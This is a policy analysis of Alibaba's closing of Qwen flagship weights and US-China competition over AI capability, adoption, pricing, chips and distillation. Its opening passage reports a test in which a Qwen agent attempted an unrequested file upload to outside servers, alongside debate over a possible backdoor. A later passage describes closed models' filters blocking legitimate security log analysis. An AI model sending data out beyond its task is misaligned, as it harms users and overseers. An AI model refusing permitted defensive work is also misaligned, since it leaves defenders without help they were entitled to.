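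Critics objected that the model might have been testing its detection rule, although the task did not ask for an upload. Alibaba's servers were the most common destination in the follow-up tests, but the 64 addresses the model produced also included some at Amazon and Microsoft, according to KIberblick's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026). The Beijing bucket did not exist when VentureBeat later queried it, though it may have existed during the test. Cohere has not published the same test for gpt-oss, Llama, DeepSeek or its own models.

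The behaviour is most likely left over from training. If Alibaba trained the model to use tools on its own cloud, the model could occasionally reproduce an upload it had seen there. Cohere says it can't tell whether the behaviour was deliberate. Bot Mutiny's *Cohere Says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Model Tried to Upload a File* (2026) reports that one early sceptic who read the published logs found strong evidence that Qwen invents suspicious web addresses, but no evidence of a planted backdoor.

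Alibaba does not appear to have replied. KIberblick reports that it had not answered VentureBeat or The Register by 27 October, and Reuters could not reach it outside business hours.

Cohere sells its own models to governments and competes with Qwen, so it gains if officials distrust Chinese weights. It asked governments to clarify whether their restrictions cover Chinese models run on government computers. But its co-founder Ivan Zhang said the company was not asking for full regulation of open-weight models, and wanted companies to treat them like any other program from the internet.

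The test supports blocking an agent's outgoing traffic except to approved destinations. That would have stopped this upload and would stop a similar one by an American model. A rule aimed only at Chinese models would need evidence that Qwen makes such uploads more often than its rivals, and that comparison is missing.

Closing a model makes such comparisons harder. Because Flash-Next is open, Cohere could publish its logs and a script that others could run on the same weights. Customers who use Qwen4-Max as an agent can record the commands it sends to their machines, but outsiders cannot repeat the test on their own copy of the weights.

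### Keeping the strongest weights private everywhere

Some people think no lab in any country should publish the weights of its most capable models, because nobody can recall published weights and users can remove the safeguards. Callahan (2026) reports in *Kimi K3 Assisted Offensive Cyber Ops ‘Without Pushback’* that a joint British and American assessment found in July that Kimi K3's safeguards failed in testing.

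Alibaba's closings are weak evidence against the common objection that American restraint would leave open models to China. The company, which makes the most downloaded open model family, withheld its best models in April and May without any American pressure. But it did not say that it closed them for safety, and in August it published a much stronger model than the ones it had withheld. If its reasons were commercial, it may also open future models for commercial reasons.

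One lab's restraint also achieves little alone. Suppose six labs can build a model that would be dangerous to publish, and each has an independent 80 per cent chance of keeping its weights private. The chance that none publishes is 0.8⁶, or about 26 per cent. If one of the six, Alibaba, were certain to keep its weights private, the chance would rise only to about 33 per cent. This policy therefore needs an agreement that binds nearly every capable lab, including Moonshot and DeepSeek.

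Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later helped write the Action Plan, objected to this kind of rule in 2024, when California was considering a safety bill called SB 1047. He argued that the developer of a general-purpose model cannot guarantee what strangers will do with it after modifying it, so a law that demands such a guarantee would in practice ban open weights. He preferred laws against harmful conduct, which would punish the person who misuses a model and leave its developer free to publish.

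The objection to relying on punishment is that it comes too late if the harm is large enough, and may never reach a criminal abroad. This is persuasive for a model that could help someone kill thousands of people, but much weaker for one that helps with ordinary fraud, which the police already investigate after the fact. The disagreement is therefore partly about how dangerous the strongest open models are, and Alibaba's decision to close a model is not evidence either way.

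Keeping weights private can also hurt defenders. After a security incident in July 2026, Hugging Face first tried to analyse its logs with leading closed models. The models' safety filters blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands, according to Hugging Face's account, as quoted by a forum user, foo12bar. The company switched to Zhipu's open GLM-5.2 on its own machines, which also kept the attackers' data and any stolen passwords in-house. Closed labs could reduce this problem by giving verified security teams a less restricted service, but a team under attack may not have time to apply.

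Beijing would have to enforce any worldwide limit on publishing weights against the labs most likely to break it, but its October draft would automatically license labs that publish restricted models as open source. DeepSeek offers supporters of a limit more encouragement than Alibaba does, because it has put its conditions for publishing weights in writing, while Alibaba has withheld some flagships and published others without announcing a comparable rule.

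## What the closing means for competition between the United States and China

The United States and China are competing over who has the most capable model and over whose models people and companies use. A country can lead in one contest and trail in the other. Whether Alibaba's closed flagships help or hurt China depends on the contest, and commentators on Alibaba don't always say which one they mean.

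### The best model and the most used model

When analysts of Chinese policy discuss competition in AI, they usually mean competition over its use. Kyle Chan told a House select committee in April that Chinese policymakers want AI to improve manufacturing, health care, science and government services, and are not aiming for artificial general intelligence. He put China's best models several months or more behind America's. JPMorganChase similarly describes the United States as betting on the most advanced models and China on rapid deployment of cheaper, "good enough" ones. *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition* (Daniels and Dohmen, 2026) describes open models as a source of soft power, which both governments now want.

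Reports on individual launches are more often about capability. Stan's article on Qwen4-Max, for example, compares the model's coding scores with those of Claude and Kimi. A commentary in Fortune on 4 August argues that the true race is between open and closed models rather than between countries. Alibaba makes both kinds, so its decisions can't settle which side is winning.

The two contests also affect each other. *Two Loops* (2026), written for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, argues that open models make it cheap to use AI in Chinese factories, logistics and robotics, and that this use then helps China improve its technology. This feedback is weaker when people download a model, because the lab learns only from what they publish, such as derivatives and research papers. A lab that hosts its model receives every request, so closing a flagship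 could give Alibaba more direct information about its users while reducing what outsiders contribute.

Commentators have interpreted the closings in three ways. Catherine Thorbecke, in the Taipei Times, warned that China could lose more than it gains by giving up openness, because free models had spread Chinese AI around the world. A more flattering interpretation is that Chinese labs now have models good enough to charge for. ChinaTalk attributed the closings to a shortage of money, and others add a shortage of chips.

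### Whether China is losing users

In July 2026, Chinese models held the top five places on OpenRouter by weekly tokens, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*. The models came from Tencent, Xiaomi, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Zhipu, and all five had open weights. Developers on OpenRouter can change models with little effort, so if the closings had driven users away from Chinese models, the loss should have appeared there quickly.

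Alibaba was missing from the top five, but Qwen had not led on OpenRouter in January either, so the April closings are not an obvious cause. China's overall position had improved. Chinese models accounted for about 16 per cent of OpenRouter's tokens in August 2025, according to *U.S.-China Competition for Artificial Intelligence Markets* (Wang and Siler-Evans, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND. By May 2026, customers used the top Chinese labs' models about as much as the top American labs' models, according to The Economist's *AI labs in the US are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals*. Other Chinese labs were supplying open models, so China could gain users while Alibaba kept its best models closed.

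OpenRouter's customers are unusual. Ordinary users still overwhelmingly chose American services when Wang and Siler-Evans studied estimated visits from 135 countries to the websites of seven American and thirteen Chinese chatbot providers. The Chinese share rose from 3 to 13 per cent in the two months after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, then fell to about 6 per cent by August, when the American share was 93 per cent. These figures leave out mobile apps, API use and downloaded models. Leaving out downloads understates China's share, because most leading American models can't be downloaded.

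These visits are still useful evidence about closed models. R1's weights were open, but people who used DeepSeek's website sent their text to a Chinese company, as customers of a closed Qwen model do. Their willingness to do so varied greatly by country. From 2024 to 2025, the Chinese share of visits rose from 5.1 to 35.3 per cent in Yemen, but only from 0.4 to 4.4 per cent in the United States. Wang and Siler-Evans found that the Chinese share tended to be higher in poorer countries, although the correlation was modest (r = −0.25). The gains were smaller in most countries allied with the United States.

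Businesses have more reason than casual users to worry about where their data goes. According to TechRepublic's *Chinese AI Models Challenge OpenAI and Anthropic on Cost and Enterprise Risk* (2026), business adoption depends on security, compliance and control of data as well as price. None of these figures measures how many firms would send confidential documents to a Chinese server, but two companies recently avoided having to do so by adapting downloaded weights. Nolan reports that Thomson Reuters moved document-review work from Claude to its own Qwen-based model. Harvey, which makes AI software for lawyers, built its Tenet model on Kimi K3.

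Such companies are still a minority. Nolan cites spending data from Ramp, an expense-management company. Of Ramp's customers that paid for AI, 6.1 per cent paid a platform that serves open and Chinese-developed models in July 2026, up from 4.5 per cent in January, while 43.5 per cent of businesses paid Anthropic and 39.7 per cent paid OpenAI. The platforms also serve American open models, so some of the 6.1 per cent may not have used Chinese ones, but the figure excludes companies that run downloaded models themselves.

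Start-ups appear keener on Chinese models. Thorbecke cites an estimate by a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, an American venture capital firm, that among companies pitching to the firm that use open-source AI, about 80 per cent use Chinese models. Companies using open-source AI may be a small share of all start-ups.

Thorbecke's warning therefore applies better to Alibaba than to China. A closed Qwen flagship can still attract people willing to use a Chinese website or API. It suits an American law firm or a European hospital much less well, but such customers can use Kimi, DeepSeek or GLM. China would lose its advantage with these customers only if most of its leading labs closed their best models at once. So far they have not: according to Hugging Face, Chinese labs supplied the biggest and strongest open model in nearly every month of 2026.

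Alibaba may also care more about paying customers than about total users. MERICS's *China’s AI competition strategy*, a comment from a German institute that studies China, notes that the profits from open models often go to foreign hosts. A closed model may attract fewer foreign users, but those who pay for it will pay Alibaba or one of its partners.

### How free weights limit what American labs can charge

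Open models can hold down American prices even if customers stay with American labs, because a customer with a good free alternative will refuse to pay much more. Suppose a completed task is worth V dollars to a customer. A closed model completes it with probability q_c and costs P_c per attempt, while an open model completes it with probability q_o and costs P_o. The customer does better with the closed model only if

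P_c < P_o + V(q_c − q_o)

The closed lab can therefore charge at most the price of the open model plus the value of the extra reliability. If the open model succeeds 80 per cent of the time for 30 cents and the closed one succeeds 90 per cent of the time, the closed lab can charge up to $2.30 for a task worth $20, but only 40 cents for a routine task worth $1.

Competition among hosts keeps P_o low, but licences can raise it. Moonshot has been seeking up to 30 per cent of the revenue that Microsoft, Amazon and Google would earn from hosting Kimi K3, according to Nolan. At 30 per cent, a host that needs 70 cents to cover its costs would have to charge $1.

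The pressure is greatest on models that are neither very cheap nor the best available. The Next Web's *The ‘death zone’* (2026) describes American companies whose models cost too much to compete with free Chinese ones but aren't good enough to justify a higher price. Mozilla's technology chief, Raffi Krikorian, told Axios that, for everyday work, cheaper models can cost up to 50 times less than frontier ones. An unnamed investor quoted by Axios predicted that open models would eventually handle 95 per cent of companies' requests.

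Alibaba puts competitive pressure on American labs even when its flagship is closed. *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* (Willison, 2026) reports that the small open Qwen matches OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, which is presumably much larger. A business that might have paid for Luna can download the 27B model instead.

Customers seem unwilling to pay much extra for the most capable models. Anthropic's Fable 5 cost about twice as much per token as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Fable 5 made up only 6 per cent of the tokens that Ramp's customers bought from Anthropic, while Sol made up 25 per cent of those they bought from OpenAI. Ramp's lead economist, Ara Kharazian, concludes that businesses won't pay a premium for the best model when a cheaper one is good enough.

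The cheaper model can also be American. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored within four points of Claude Opus 5.5 at about an eighth of the cost per task ($1.27 against $10.04). OpenAI may therefore limit Anthropic's prices as much as any Chinese lab does.

The RAND study supports this for an earlier period. In July 2025, Chinese labs charged between a sixth and a quarter as much as American ones for API access, but labs in each country charged roughly the same as their domestic rivals, which Wang and Siler-Evans took as a sign that domestic competition was setting prices. They also doubted that price explained which chatbot most people used, since about 98 per cent of ChatGPT's users paid nothing. They thought American companies might have to cut prices if Chinese models kept spreading. Chinese models have spread a good deal since then, but Kharazian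 found no sign by July 2026 that open models had reduced spending on OpenAI or Anthropic.

In *Flooding the AI Frontier*, the blogger bturtel expects Chinese labs to do better in a price war because they depend less on the prospect of profits to raise money. This argument was more plausible before Zhipu and MiniMax went public.

A closed Chinese model can also limit American prices if it is as cheap as Qwen4-Max. But Alibaba can raise that price at any time, which it could not do if other companies were free to host the model.

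### Whether the closed Qwen models were worth paying for

The newsletter writer aiproem makes the best case that Chinese labs can charge for their models. Zhipu's GLM-5.1 costs about 70 per cent less than Claude Sonnet 4.6 for output and about 50 per cent less for ordinary input. But a coding agent rereads the same files many times, and labs charge a discounted rate for text they have already processed. According to aiproem, anyone who compares only list prices will badly underestimate how much the labs earn from each customer. Il Sole 24 Ore, the Italian business newspaper, adds that Alibaba's cheaper and open models draw developers to its platform, where it sells its best model.

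A closed model should be easier to sell if it is better than anything customers can download. The table compares closed Qwen flagships with open rivals and the leading American model on the Intelligence Index, which Artificial Analysis compiles from several tests. Scores are comparable only within a row, because Artificial Analysis has revised the index. For the open rivals and the American model, the May row uses April scores and the November row uses October scores.

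| 2026 | Closed Qwen flagship | Best open-weight rival | Leading American model |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Qwen3.6-Max-Preview, 52 | Kimi K2.6 and MiMo V2.5 Pro, 54 | GPT-5.5, 60 |
| May | Qwen3.7-Max, 56.6 | Kimi K2.6 and MiMo V2.5 Pro, 54 | GPT-5.5, 60 |
| November | Qwen4-Max, 43 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 46 | Claude Opus 5.5, 58 |

The rivals' April scores come from Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026). *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* gives Qwen's May score, and TecStudio's *Qwen4-Max fica 3 pontos atrás do Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) gives the November score.

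Alibaba's closed flagship did not beat the best open model until May, when Qwen3.7-Max led by less than three points. In January, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave the closed Qwen3-Max-Thinking 40 points and the open Kimi K2.5 47. Alibaba thus had a clear reason to expect a premium for Qwen3.7-Max, but not for its other closed flagships.

Qwen3.8-Max, the flagship that Alibaba opened in August, was more competitive than most of the flagships it kept closed. The Decoder's *Qwen3.8 Max catches Claude Opus 4.8 but Kimi K3 still scores higher* reports 56 points for Qwen3.8-Max and Claude Opus 4.8, and 57 for Kimi K3. Scores reported elsewhere are slightly higher but in the same order. Qwen3.8-Max beat Kimi K3 on a test of office work, but it took 64 steps per task, compared with 14 for its predecessor.

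How far China trails in capability also depends on the tests. When Artificial Analysis introduced version 5 of its index on 27 October, the gap between the best closed model and the best open one widened from 3 points to 12. The new version relies more on tests with private questions or answers, and adds scientific research tasks. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 67 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, the highest of any model, but 34 per cent on Terminal-Bench-Science, where GPT-6 Astra scored 63. Labs may have tuned their models to the older public tests, or Chinese models may be worse at science, and the index can't show which.

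People comparing answers side by side see a smaller difference. The website Arena shows visitors two anonymous answers, asks which is better, and turns the votes into chess-style Elo ratings. In early August, Qwen3.8-Max was sixth with 1,497 points, ten behind the leader, Claude Fable 5, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary on a Chinese technology site. By late November it had fallen to 26th with 1,484, while Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527, IT之家 reported. Qwen4-Max had just entered Arena's separate ranking of agents, in 18th place.

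A model that leads another by d points should win a share 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) of the votes between them, ignoring ties. A ten-point lead gives about 51 per cent, and Gemini's 43-point lead over Qwen3.8-Max gives about 56 per cent. An ordinary user could easily miss a difference that small, although it may be much larger for difficult work. This helps explain how China can gain users while trailing in capability.

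Alibaba's prices are another reason to doubt that the closings show confidence. In May it charged $2.50 per million input tokens and $7.50 per million output tokens for Qwen3.7-Max, and it charges 40 per cent less for Qwen4-Max. Chinese labs can evidently charge for good models without closing them. Moonshot raised its output price from $4 for Kimi K2.6 to $15 for K3, according to Artificial Analysis (2026), even though it had promised to publish K3's weights. That put K3's cost per task at $0.94, close to the $1.04 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The price of K3.1 Pro has come down to $10, still more than twice Alibaba's. DeepSeek, which also publishes weights, had a gross margin of 82.9 per cent on its API business in the first seven months of 2026, according to Nolan.

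### Why a chip shortage favours open weights

By April, Chinese technology companies faced high research costs, large spending commitments and American limits on chips (Fortune (2026)). A lack of money could help explain the closings, because a lab that withholds its weights can collect all the revenue from its model. A lack of chips is instead a reason to publish weights and let other companies do the hosting.

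Sources disagree even on whether Chinese labs are short of money. ChinaTalk found little state support for labs, while Wang and Siler-Evans write that Chinese companies rely extensively on subsidies from the government and state-owned firms for training, computing and electricity. Cheap electricity or computing would not necessarily appear as an investment in a lab, which may explain part of the difference.

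The number of chips needed to serve a flagship can be estimated from the model's size and how much customers use it. A model does about two arithmetic operations per active parameter for each token, so Qwen4-Max, with 71 billion active parameters, does about 142 billion operations per token. If its customers use a trillion tokens a day and each chip does 200 trillion useful operations a second, Alibaba needs about 8,200 chips running day and night, and more to handle busy hours. It can't use those chips to train the next model at the same time.

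If the weights are open, Microsoft or a small host in Norway can supply some of the 8,200 chips. American export controls don't stop an American company from running a Chinese model on its own Nvidia processors. Outside hosting is especially useful to Moonshot, whose proposed deals with American cloud companies would also bring it revenue. Alibaba has its own data centres and chip design unit and needs this help less, so its closings look more like the choice of a company with enough chips than of one short of them.

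The United States tightened its limits on AI chips on 19 November, three days after Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max. Chinese labs had been using Nvidia chips in overseas data centres without importing them. The new rule requires a licence for advanced AI chips going to data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). By early December, Congress was considering stricter controls.

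Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). When a lab releases a major model every year instead of every six months, the average age of its newest model rises from three months to six, so customers would typically be using older technology even if each new model were as advanced as before.

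The rule could limit the capability of Chinese models more than their use. It makes training harder, and it makes closed models harder to serve from rented chips abroad. It does not appear to stop a foreign host from running weights it has already downloaded, because the host supplies computing power to its own customers, not to a Chinese company. Labs without a large cloud business would then have even more reason to publish their weights. For Alibaba, the main effect may be on investment, which Eddie Wu has said might fall.

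### The dispute over distillation

Chinese labs can save some computing by training on answers from stronger American models, and American companies accuse them of doing so without permission. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of this in early 2025, as the Takshashila Institution recounts. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have since begun using an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, to share information about attempts to copy their models, according to City AM's *US AI firms team up to avoid another Deepseek moment*. They worry that they will spend enormous sums on a model, expecting customers to pay for it, and a rival will then train a similar one for much less.

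How much money distillation saves is hard to establish. The Takshashila Institution gives distillation as one reason Chinese models are cheap to train, and also cites DeepSeek's disclosure that R1 cost $294,000 to train on 512 Nvidia H800 chips. That figure covers only the reasoning training that DeepSeek added to a base model it had already built, so it isn't comparable to an American lab's whole budget. A model's resemblance to ChatGPT is also weak evidence of deliberate copying, because the internet contains a lot of text that ChatGPT wrote.

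Distillation matters to both contests. If Chinese labs rely on it heavily, each American advance also helps them catch up, and American labs can't easily build a lasting lead while selling access to their best models. If the American companies block it, Chinese labs will have to replace the American models' answers with their own experiments and reinforcement learning, which require chips that Washington is trying to keep from them. ChinaTalk suggested in April that distillation might let labs keep producing second-rate open models cheaply even after the best ones closed.

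Closing a flagship only partly protects Alibaba from rivals training on its model's answers. A rival can still pay for API access and collect them, as DeepSeek allegedly did with OpenAI's models. At Qwen4-Max's price of $4.50 per million output tokens, a billion tokens of answers would cost $4,500, plus the cost of the prompts.
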